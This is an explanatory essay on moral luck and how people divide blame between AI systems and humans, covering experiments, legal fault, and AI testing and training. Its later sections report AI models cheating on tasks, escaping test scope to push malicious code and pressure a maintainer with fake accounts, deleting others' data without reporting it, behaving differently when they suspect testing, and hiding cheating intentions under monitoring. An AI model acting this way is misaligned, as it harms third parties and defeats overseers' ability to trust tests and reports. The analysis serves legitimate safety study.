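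This quantity should be positive if people judge machines more by results than they judge humans, and close to zero if they treat luck the same way for both. If Stuart and Kneer are right, it should be negative, and the agent should get less blame after the death than after the lucky escape. If blame falls because people are looking for a human to blame, it should fall mainly when the story mentions the firm.

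The experiment would need about 1,400 people, or 350 for each combination of scheduler and ending. This would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the death raised blame for the clerk by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly as in the bathtub story, but had no effect on blame for the agent. Stuart and Kneer had about 43 people for each of their 12 versions. Researchers should also use many different stories and state their predictions in advance, so that no finding depends on the details of one story or on a pattern they noticed afterwards. A separate group could read both endings, to test whether any effect remains when people can compare them directly.

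New data would be valuable even if the original experiments had agreed, because all four projects above that varied the result collected their data before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Few of their participants could have used an AI system that plans and acts on its own, so most had to imagine what one would be like.

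## Experiments on how blame is divided between machines and people

People who think it makes no sense to blame Alder's agent for a patient's death may still want to blame somebody. Most of the experiments on machines described so far cannot show whom, because participants judged only a machine or a human in the same role. When a person and a machine are both involved, participants might leave part of the blame unassigned, put it on the machine anyway, or put it on the nearest human. Stuart and Kneer explain the inverse outcome effect by saying that people look for a responsible human after a harm, which would make the last option more likely.

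### Danaher's retribution gap

In a 2016 paper, John Danaher gave a psychological reason to worry about responsibility gaps. He argued that people are retributivists, meaning that when an agent causes harm, they want to hold somebody morally responsible and punish them. He used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves to be punished.

A retribution gap therefore depends on what people deserve as well as on what other people want. In the careless version of the two-firms example, the patient's family may be furious with Alder, but there is no retribution gap because Alder did something wrong. In the careful version, there is a gap if the family still wants someone punished.

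Danaher feared that people would satisfy their wish to punish by blaming the wrong party, which he called moral scapegoating. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) points out that this could happen by mistake or deliberately, for example if a manufacturer encouraged the public to blame its robot. Danaher also thought people might lose trust in the law if they kept seeing harms go unpunished.

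After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection to the crash, according to *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). Feier and colleagues suggest that a retribution gap could explain this, but the attackers may instead have wanted dangerous cars off their streets.

Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that people's retributive intuitions cannot justify retribution when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for these intuitions, much as they might for their implicit biases. This is good advice if Danaher is right about how people react, which experiments can test.

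### A general, a pilot and a war crime

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example of the autonomous aircraft into an experiment. In their story, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions.

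After exclusions, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany took part, and each read one version in their own language. They rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were. The table shows the differences in ratings between the two versions in Cohen's d.

| | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more responsible the human pilot was than the robot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
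| How much more responsible the general was for sending the robot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Difference in the average for pilot and general together | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less responsible than Woods, but its average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near the midpoint in Japan. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot, so they seem to have assigned him some of the responsibility that they did not assign to the robot.

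The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. Kneer and Christen conclude that people want to hold someone responsible even in a case where Sparrow thinks nobody is. They are probably right that there was no large gap, but there might have been a small one. The general gained less than the pilot lost in all three countries, measured in standard deviations. The average difference for the pair was 0.16, and an experiment of this size would detect a real difference that small only about three times in ten.

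In a 2023 draft, Kneer and Christen also concluded that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. Their evidence was that participants held the general who sent the robot less responsible than Woods. This comparison is misleading because Woods chose to bomb people who had surrendered, while the general had only ordered an attack on a factory. A fairer comparison is between the general who sent a robot and the general who sent a human, and participants judged the one who sent the robot more harshly.

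The experiment does not fully test Danaher's claim, because nobody asked participants whether they wanted to punish anyone. Some may have rated the general as responsible because they thought he owed an explanation. Kneer and Christen describe the evidence that people are natural retributivists as mixed. The experiment also does not test the effect of luck, because the soldiers die in both versions. Participants might have held the general much less responsible, or just as responsible, if the robot had dropped the same bomb and missed.

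### Paying for a machine's mistakes

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, ticket prices at its rival Lufthansa rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies cannot hide behind algorithms. Feier and colleagues wanted to know whether blaming a machine does help people avoid blame.

An experiment at a German university in 2019 had 149 participants and used real money. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to submit their own answers or delegate by submitting another party's. For about half of them this party was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The experimenters picked one of the ten submitted answers at random. A third person received extra money only if that answer was correct.

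That third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. The person set an amount for each combination of choice and result before learning which one had occurred. The average adjustments were positive even after failures, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

| | Good result | Bad result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, when the alternative was a person | 20.28 | 7.29 | 12.99 |
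| Delegated to a person | 20.94 | 8.26 | 12.68 |
| Own answers, when the alternative was a machine | 23.78 | 8.53 | 15.25 |
| Delegated to a machine | 27.00 | 12.96 | 14.04 |

After a bad result, people who had delegated to a machine earned 4.43 units more than people who had used their own answers (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made a difference of only 0.97 units (p = 0.559). After a good result, neither kind of delegation made a clear difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape blame for a failure by delegating to a machine but not to a person.

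This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it requires the 4.43 units to be reliably larger than the 0.97 units, and Feier and colleagues did not report testing this. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values gives p ≈ 0.2, so the two kinds of delegation may not differ. Delegating to a machine also earned people 3.22 units more after a good result, though this could be chance (p = 0.106). The advantage after a bad result was only 1.21 units (about 12 cents) larger. Participants may have been slightly more generous to people who chose the machine, whatever the result.

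The last column shows a much larger effect, which is also closer to moral luck. Even if an agent had solved eight of the ten puzzles, there was a 20% chance that the experimenters would pick a wrong answer. Participants had seen how often the possible agents made mistakes, so a single failure gave them almost no reason to think that delegating had been unwise. They still gave people who delegated about 13 or 14 units less when the result was bad, even though they could see the good and the bad case side by side. In that format, most of Kneer and Machery's participants had blamed lucky and unlucky people equally. Lower pay does not necessarily reflect blame, though, because someone who has just gained money may feel more generous than someone who has not.

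The result had about the same effect whether people had delegated to a person (12.68 units) or to a machine (14.04). This suggests that people are not much more forgiving of bad luck when it comes through a machine.

Participants did not try to avoid blame by delegating to the machine either. When the alternative was a machine, 56% of participants delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, and this difference could easily be chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Only a few euros were at stake and nobody had a reputation to protect, so a company facing a lawsuit might behave differently.

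### Why some people blame the machine and others do not

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Participants considered stories in which AI systems made harmful decisions about people, and said how much they blamed the system, its developers and its users. They blamed both developers and users heavily, and there was little sign that the AI's involvement reduced the blame on either group.

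The studies also tested whether AI systems that explain their decisions make it easier to hold humans responsible, as some scholars hope. Adding a simple explanation made no difference. But when the explanation was openly discriminatory, for instance because it referred to race or gender, participants put more blame on the developers and users, but no more on the AI system.

Perceived harm had a similarly uneven effect. It mainly affected how much people blamed users, while perceived unfairness mainly affected how much they blamed developers. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI system. This fits the idea that people respond to worse harm by looking for a human to blame. But a more harmful decision is often also a worse decision, so the finding does not show how people respond when the same decision turns out well or badly by luck.

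Lima and colleagues report that blame for the AI system depended mostly on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who rejected the idea did not blame the system, while those who accepted it blamed the system as much as they blamed the humans. This is almost circular as an explanation, but it helps with interpreting averages. If Kneer and Christen's participants were divided in the same way, the robot pilot's middling average may match hardly anyone's opinion.

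Lima and colleagues asked how people spread blame among a system, its developers and its users. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier and colleagues asked whether someone is judged less harshly for using a machine than for doing the task alone. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because a user could get a lot of blame for an AI system's decision and still get less than if the decision had been entirely the user's own.

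### How much the machine decides for itself

An AI system that follows orders seems less to blame than one that makes its own plans. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks into bank accounts to do it. Participants rated the user and the system separately from 0 to 100, so they could rate both high or both low.

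The 50 people who read this story in the first study gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. A second study, with about 50 people for each version, varied how much the system decided. Participants blamed the user far more when the user told the system to hack the accounts (87, against 47 for the system). They blamed the system more when the user asked only for money (74, against 50 for the user).

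In a third version, the system set its own goal. It hacked the accounts because it reasoned that money would give it more influence over society. The user hadn't asked for this, but participants still gave the user an average blame rating of 49. People therefore seem willing to give a person some blame merely for using the system. This interpretation needs some caution because 49 is also close to the middle of the scale, and opinions about the user varied widely in the first study.

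Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so the AI system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The next table combines both sets of stories to compare how much people blamed a human and an AI system for doing the same thing.

| What the agent did | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked them because the other said to | 87 | 47 |
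| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more than the machine in every row. The largest difference was for following an order to hack, perhaps because a human can refuse. Carro and Lagnado similarly suggest that people see an AI system as less free to depart from its instructions. The smallest difference was for choosing to hack, which fits the finding that people judge machines more like humans if they think the machines can plan.

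The fourth study adds a developer, which makes it resemble the careless version of the two-firms example. In one version, the developer's security tests showed that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally in both versions. If this holds for blame more generally, a firm would gain little by choosing not to look for a danger. But the user asked for the hacking in the first version and only for money in the second, so the developers' situations differed in more than whether they ran the tests.

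Mentioning the developer hardly changed how much participants blamed the AI system, but it reduced how much they blamed the user. The reduction was larger when the user had asked only for money. In that version, Carro and Lagnado also had the user leave the system unsupervised, which gave participants a new reason to blame the user. Participants seem to have put some of the blame on the user in the earlier story because it had no other human in it.

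The fifth study makes this explanation less certain. Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, without adding a human. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 28, down from 50 in the comparison study, while the language model got 70 and the tool 79. Perhaps adding anything else to blame, human or not, reduces blame for the user. But the participants were also older, with an average age of about 45 compared with 38 in the other study, and older people may judge AI users differently.

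All five studies used one story about a deliberate crime, and they show how blame changes with what each party decides. Because the hacking always succeeded, the studies do not show whether participants would have blamed the user less if the bank had blocked the transfers.

### Where jurors move the machine's share

An AI system cannot pay compensation, and American law does not treat it as a person that can be at fault. A juror who thinks the system is partly at fault for a harm must therefore divide all the fault among other parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this in an experiment with 199 American mock jurors.

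Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm. In one, a cloned voice convinces a fraudster's victims that a fake kidnapping is real. In the others, a man with kidney problems follows an AI-written diet plan, an AI system leaks an author's manuscript, and an AI agent deletes business data from a shared server. After some training in what legal fault means, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself.

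Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. Participants faulted the AI more often in the manuscript and server stories, where the company had also contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI agent 65% for deleting data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to fault the company separately. Another faulted an AI system less, reasoning that it was the company's job to teach it not to reveal confidential material.

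Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the AI system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical answers about the manuscript did quite different things:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
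| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Juror A gave the AI system's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the other three parties in the same proportions as before, so the victim's share became 10/85 ≈ 12%. Juror C lowered the company's share and gave more to the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's fault goes to the victim or the user.

How common this is depends on what counts as a leak. If the company ought to take the AI system's entire share, as Juror A thought, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the system (73%). It went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. If it is also acceptable to keep the proportions, as Juror B did, fault leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

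The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards users and victims. Juror B may have had no view about who should take on the machine's share, since the percentages had to add up to 100 again. Even the lower figure may be too high, because people rarely give exactly the same percentages twice. No group in the experiment divided the fault a second time without being told anything about the AI system, so it is hard to know how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

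Leakage matters because it can reduce what an injured person is paid. If the victim's share of the blame rises from 10% to 25%, compensation for a $100,000 loss may fall from $90,000 to $75,000. Under some American rules, a change of one percentage point can cost far more, because of thresholds that Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs. In some states, for example, victims who are at least 50% at fault get nothing, while a victim at 49% could recover $51,000. Defendants face cliffs too. Under joint and several liability, a company that is only 1% at fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed.

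In the last part of the experiment, participants learned some of these rules, saw a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars, and divided the fault again. Nguyen and colleagues expected some of them to adjust their findings to help the victim, but only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed a cliff that the juror had learned about, compared with 3 of 131 verdicts (2.3%) that crossed the same thresholds among jurors who had learned only rules without cliffs. One juror moved the victim from 50% to 49%, and another raised the company from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything. None of the jurors who crossed a cliff mentioned the rule or its effect on compensation when explaining the change, although one wrote that the company should be "fined at a higher rate".

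These jurors mostly did not base their judgments of fault on the legal consequences of their verdict. The experiment cannot show whether the harm itself influenced them, because someone was harmed in every story.

### Whether people leave a gap

When a machine is involved, people seem to leave at most a small part of the blame unassigned. They divide it between the machine and the humans around it, and they usually blame a human more than a machine for doing the same thing. The best evidence comes from experiments that include an all-human version, since only these can show whether people assign less blame in total when a machine replaces a person. Kneer and Christen ran one such experiment. Feier and colleagues describe another, by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp, in which participants shared a decision about money with either a person or a machine. Perceived responsibility and guilt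 did not clearly differ between the two.

Feier and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people place less blame on someone who monitors an AI system than on someone who works without one. This doesn't necessarily reduce the total blame, because people may also blame the system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an accident outside their control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Something like this may have happened when the jurors moved an AI system's fault to its user or victim, and when the participants gave a user about half the maximum blame for a plan that the AI system had generated on its own. But people do not always blame the nearest human. When Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer who had skipped the safety tests, the developer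 got a large share of the responsibility and the user got less.

Much less is known about how much the result affects these judgments. Of the experiments that asked about a machine and the people behind it, only the one by Feier and colleagues compared a good result with a bad one. The result mattered about as much for people who had relied on a machine as for people who had relied on another person. Lima and colleagues found that greater harm increases blame for users but not for machines, which is a reason to suspect that a death would direct attention to humans. To confirm this, researchers would have to tell the same story with a lucky ending and ask participants about everyone involved.

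If people react to real events as they do to these stories, the order in which facts emerge could strongly affect who gets blamed. The first reports of the death after Alder's release would probably mention the hospital and its scheduling agent, since nobody outside Alder would know yet which tests it had run. The hospital could then get blame that would have gone to Alder if the first reports had mentioned the skipped test.

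## Judging AI systems by what they do in tests and training

Many participants in these experiments blamed a machine, but their answers cannot show that a machine deserves blame. Suppose Alder's agent guesses at a date it cannot read, and a patient dies. Someone who blames the agent may mean only that it acted badly, because it should have passed the date to a clerk, or they may mean that it is blameworthy. The first claim is easy to accept, and a developer testing a system before release needs only that one. Whether the second, stronger claim is true depends on what kind of thing the agent is.

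### Whether present systems can deserve blame

Accounts of blameworthiness usually require that an agent can respond to reasons and that it knew or intended enough of what it did. Many also require that the agent can answer for its conduct or that sanctions can affect it.

AI systems do best at responding to reasons. In the best-known account of this ability, a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a responsible agent must recognise reasons in a consistent pattern and act on at least some of them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 AI models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% under the strictest, which forbade cheating. Four models cheated more often after a warning, but each model tried each task only once per set of instructions (1,518 runs in total),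 so chance could explain some of these increases.

It is less clear what the models were responding to. The strictest instructions also threatened automatic failure, so a model might cheat less because it is sensitive to failing the task and not to dishonesty. Some employees are like this too, and we still blame them when they cheat.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has some of them. They point out that people still set most AI agents' goals, and they consider it an open question how far such agents can get towards genuine reasoning. That doubt about reasoning is now harder to defend. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable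 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A system that can do this can surely follow the argument for checking a date, but its mathematical ability is no evidence that a patient's life matters to it apart from the goal somebody gave it.

Knowledge is harder to assess, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts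 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. We would call this wilful blindness in a human and blame them for it. But with a model, the answer to a direct question may have little connection with whatever guides its actions. Something that has no influence on conduct is hardly a belief, so in that case it would be misleading to say the model knew that an attack would harm real people.

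A similar problem affects answerability. In other experiments, AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat. The models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often they said the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. People also make up reasons after the event, but an agent can write a fluent excuse for almost anything. The family of a dead patient needs a true account, and for now they are more likely to get one from the records that Alder and the hospital keep than from the agent.

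The strongest case against blaming machines concerns sanctions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it, physically or mentally. The capacity to be affected is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Present artefacts lack this capacity, but the chapter leaves open whether future ones might have it. If scientists replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, it would be rash to insist that the result could not feel pain.

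A developer can retrain an agent, and this changes its conduct more reliably than punishment changes a person's, but retraining is closer to repair than to blame. In 1962, P. F. Strawson distinguished between resenting someone and regarding them as something to manage, treat or train, and retraining belongs in the second category. Retraining also applies to every copy of the agent, including thousands that never encountered an odd date, and it would be strange to say they were all being punished for what one copy did.

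Present systems therefore seem to meet only some of the conditions for blame. They respond to many reasons and have something like knowledge, but they do not always act on that knowledge, their accounts of themselves are unreliable, and nobody has shown that blame can affect them. This is enough to justify criticising an agent's conduct, but not resenting the agent.

### Dispositions that somebody else designed

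Even an agent that met all these conditions would be subject to constitutive luck, because it did not choose its training any more than a child chooses its genes or parents. But unlike most children, an AI system has a designer who chose its training to produce certain behaviour. Philosophers have used thought experiments about people with such designers to question whether anyone is ever to blame.

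Derk Pereboom's version, from 2001, concerns a Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Pereboom gives Plum four different histories:

1. Neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community drilled him in selfish reasoning when he was too young to resist.
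4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier events determine everything that people do.

Whatever his history, Plum acts on his own desires, nobody forces him, and he can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not to blame if neuroscientists are controlling his brain, and that no step from one history to the next changes enough to make him blameworthy. It follows that Plum is not to blame even if he grew up normally, and neither is anybody else in such a world.

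Alfred Mele set out a simpler argument in 2006, without endorsing it. A goddess called Diana wants a particular act done, so she puts together a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do it 30 years later. The argument is that if the way Diana made Ernie means he is not responsible for the act, and if there is no important difference between him and anyone else whose acts are determined by earlier events, then no such person is responsible.

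Alder's agent most resembles the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life. The comparison with Ernie is weaker, because Diana foresaw and wanted what he did, while Alder never wanted its agent to guess at dates. Chai and Railton stress that developers train the models behind such agents with generic learning methods on huge amounts of data, and do not write rules for each situation. So the manipulation argument fits behaviour that a company instils on purpose, such as steering shoppers towards its own products, much better than it fits behaviour the company did not expect.

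The main reply, which Michael McKenna has defended, reverses Pereboom's argument. We are confident that an ordinary selfish murderer is to blame. If there is no important difference between the histories, then Plum is also to blame when neuroscientists programmed him, odd as that sounds. Blame depends on what an agent can now understand and do, not on where these abilities came from. Both sides can accept that the histories are alike, so the dispute is over whether one is surer that the programmed Plum is innocent or that the ordinary Plum is guilty. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this choice by holding that history does matter, because responsible agents must have taken ownership of how they make decisions. An AI agent fresh from training has had no chance comparable to the years an adult has had to reconsider what his parents taught him.

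McKenna's reply applies only to agents that already meet the other conditions for blame. Plum meets them by stipulation, but nobody has shown that Alder's agent does. That is a stronger reason to doubt that the agent can be blameworthy than the fact that it was designed. Blaming the agent would not excuse Alder either. If Ernie does something wrong, Diana is to blame for it whether or not Ernie is too. Alder has less foresight than Diana but more continuing power, since it can still change its agent's dispositions, and leaving a dangerous one in place after finding it would be Alder's own act.

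### Tests in which nobody can be hurt

Developers look for dangerous dispositions mainly by testing. In a well-built safety test, the system can do no damage, so graders have no harm to react to and can judge only what the system did. This removes almost all resultant luck.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, for example, it put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to see whether they would go out of bounds. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Neither model caused anyone a loss, but the older one clearly behaved worse.

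The security company Gray Swan runs similar tests on many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. In a real office the other team might have had a backup, or might have lost a month's work. The agent would have been equally careless either way, and it gets the same mark on the test.

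Tests also reduce circumstantial luck, which is almost impossible to do with people. Nobody can rerun the life of Nagel's man in Argentina to find out what he would have done in Germany, but a developer can put a copy of its agent in the tempting situation a thousand times. Zimmerman and Hartman would disagree about whether the copy's behavior counts against the original. Alder can decide whether to release the agent without settling this, because a disposition to guess at dates is a good reason to hold the agent back even if the disposition is nobody's fault.

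Testers still choose the temptations, so cheating rates in tests are not estimates of how often an agent cheats in ordinary use. In earlier cybersecurity tests by AISI, five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Kouremetis's tests, the average was 33.0% before any warning. These figures can't be compared with one another or with Gray Swan's, because the models, tasks and definitions of cheating all differed. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of a million real tasks, it would cheat 8,000 times, but most real tasks probably offer less temptation than a test written to tempt it.

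Tests are occasionally less isolated than the testers believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Suppose a model follows its instructions and makes the same moves in two such tests, but only one has the faulty connection. Only that test leads to a break-in at a real company. The break-in is a good reason to think worse of whoever set up the connection, but not of the model, unless the model came across signs that its target was real.

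Mythos 5's attack on the software project is almost the reverse case, because the model had much less excuse and the attack happened to do no damage. AISI (2026) still treated the attack as a serious incident, as judging by conduct requires.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

A test of an AI system is useful only if the system behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. A test can fail this condition if its subject is like Kant's shopkeeper, who gives honest change because it is good for business and would pass any test he could recognise as one.

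AI models now often suspect that they are in a test. In one of the pre-release tests covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can believe it and still behave normally. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it.

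Anthropic has looked for signs that the suspicion makes a difference. Its investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits and scored how far awareness of a test shaped what it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the size of the effect could matter enormously. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will see a rate of

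0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, the rate there will be

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.1%.

These numbers are invented, and the true effect may be small or even go the other way. A model that thinks someone is watching might behave better, but one that thinks its victims are imaginary might behave worse, as Mythos 5 perhaps did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. That is sensible, given how poor Mythos 5's grounds were for thinking it was in one. Testers should be more cautious about good conduct. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is strong evidence that Anthropic has changed something, since the same kind of test caught the older model so often, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it were sure nobody was watching.

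### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Many of the dispositions that tests reveal come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Developers can base the score on the final result, on the steps that led to it, or on both. This is similar to choosing whether to judge Alder by the death or by the skipped test, except that the developers' judgement also shapes the character of the system they are judging.

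Suppose a scheduling agent can either check an unclear date with a clerk or skip the check. Skipping works 95% of the time. Checking works 99% of the time, but it uses time that the developer values at 0.05 points. If a success earns one point and a failure earns nothing, the average scores are

skipping: 0.95

checking: 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94.

The careless method scores slightly higher, so with enough practice the agent will learn it, even though it fails five times as often. The next table shows what happens if the developer also deducts a point for each failure, or instead adds a small bonus for making the check.

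| What the developer rewards | Skipping the check | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Success, minus 1 point for each failure | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Success, plus 0.02 points for checking | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The problem with a developer rewarding success alone is that a lost appointment counts as no worse than earning nothing. If failures lower the score enough, rewarding results favours care. Luck is not the problem, because training averages over so many attempts that lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out, whereas a juror sees only one result. After a few thousand attempts with each method, even a difference of 0.01 can be distinguished from chance.

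This remedy works only if the developer notices the failures. If it notices just one lost appointment in five and counts the others as successes, skipping scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 even with the penalty, while checking scores 0.998 − 0.002 − 0.05 = 0.946. The careless method again scores higher, and by a wider margin than before. A score is likely to leave out harms that appear late or far away, like a patient's death months after a missed appointment.

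Rewarding the steps avoids this difficulty, and early research was encouraging. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding steps with rewarding final answers on school mathematics problems. The two methods produced about as many correct answers, but getting sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned scorer that imitated such feedback. Their best system cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%. Like the careless firm whose patients all survive, such solutions reach a good result through a bad process, and a grader who looks only at the answer cannot tell them from good work.

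For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human ratings of single steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one scorer on these step ratings and another on final answers. When each scorer had to pick the best of many attempted solutions, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72%. The study tested only how well the scorers choose between finished solutions, so it does not show what happens when a model is trained for months to get high scores from them.

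In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a model that learned to reason largely from rewards for correct final answers. The company's researchers had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up, partly because it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was right, and partly because the model learned to exploit the scorer. Two months later Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing down an intention to cheat, it mostly stopped writing it down but kept cheating.

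The scheduling example shows why. Suppose the agent can add a log entry that looks like a check without asking anyone, and loses 0.005 points for doing so. It then scores 0.95 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.965, more than the 0.96 it would get for a real check. A bigger bonus would not help, because the fake check would earn it too. The developer has to make the fake harder to produce or easier to detect, for instance by rewarding the agent only if the clerk's system shows that a question arrived.

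A model's written reasoning is especially easy to spoil in this way, and it is also one of the best sources of evidence about why the model did something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that rewarding steps may require developers to train this reasoning directly, which could make it less useful for monitoring, though it concedes that the safety benefits might outweigh that loss. Developers can avoid some of this conflict by rewarding what an agent does, such as contacting the clerk, without training what it writes to itself beforehand.

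A model that learns bad habits in training may also misbehave in other ways. The headline of Cawley's (2026) article on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses this fear, and there is some evidence for it. An Anthropic study of August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to worse misconduct of other kinds, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An agent that learns to guess at dates might then learn to falsely report that it has phoned patients.

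Alder could do the scheduling calculation before training begins. If Alder rewards only completed bookings, it can foresee that its agent will learn to guess, even though it cannot foresee which hospital's records will cause the agent to fail. Alder would then have chosen to make the agent careless, which would be bad luck for the agent.

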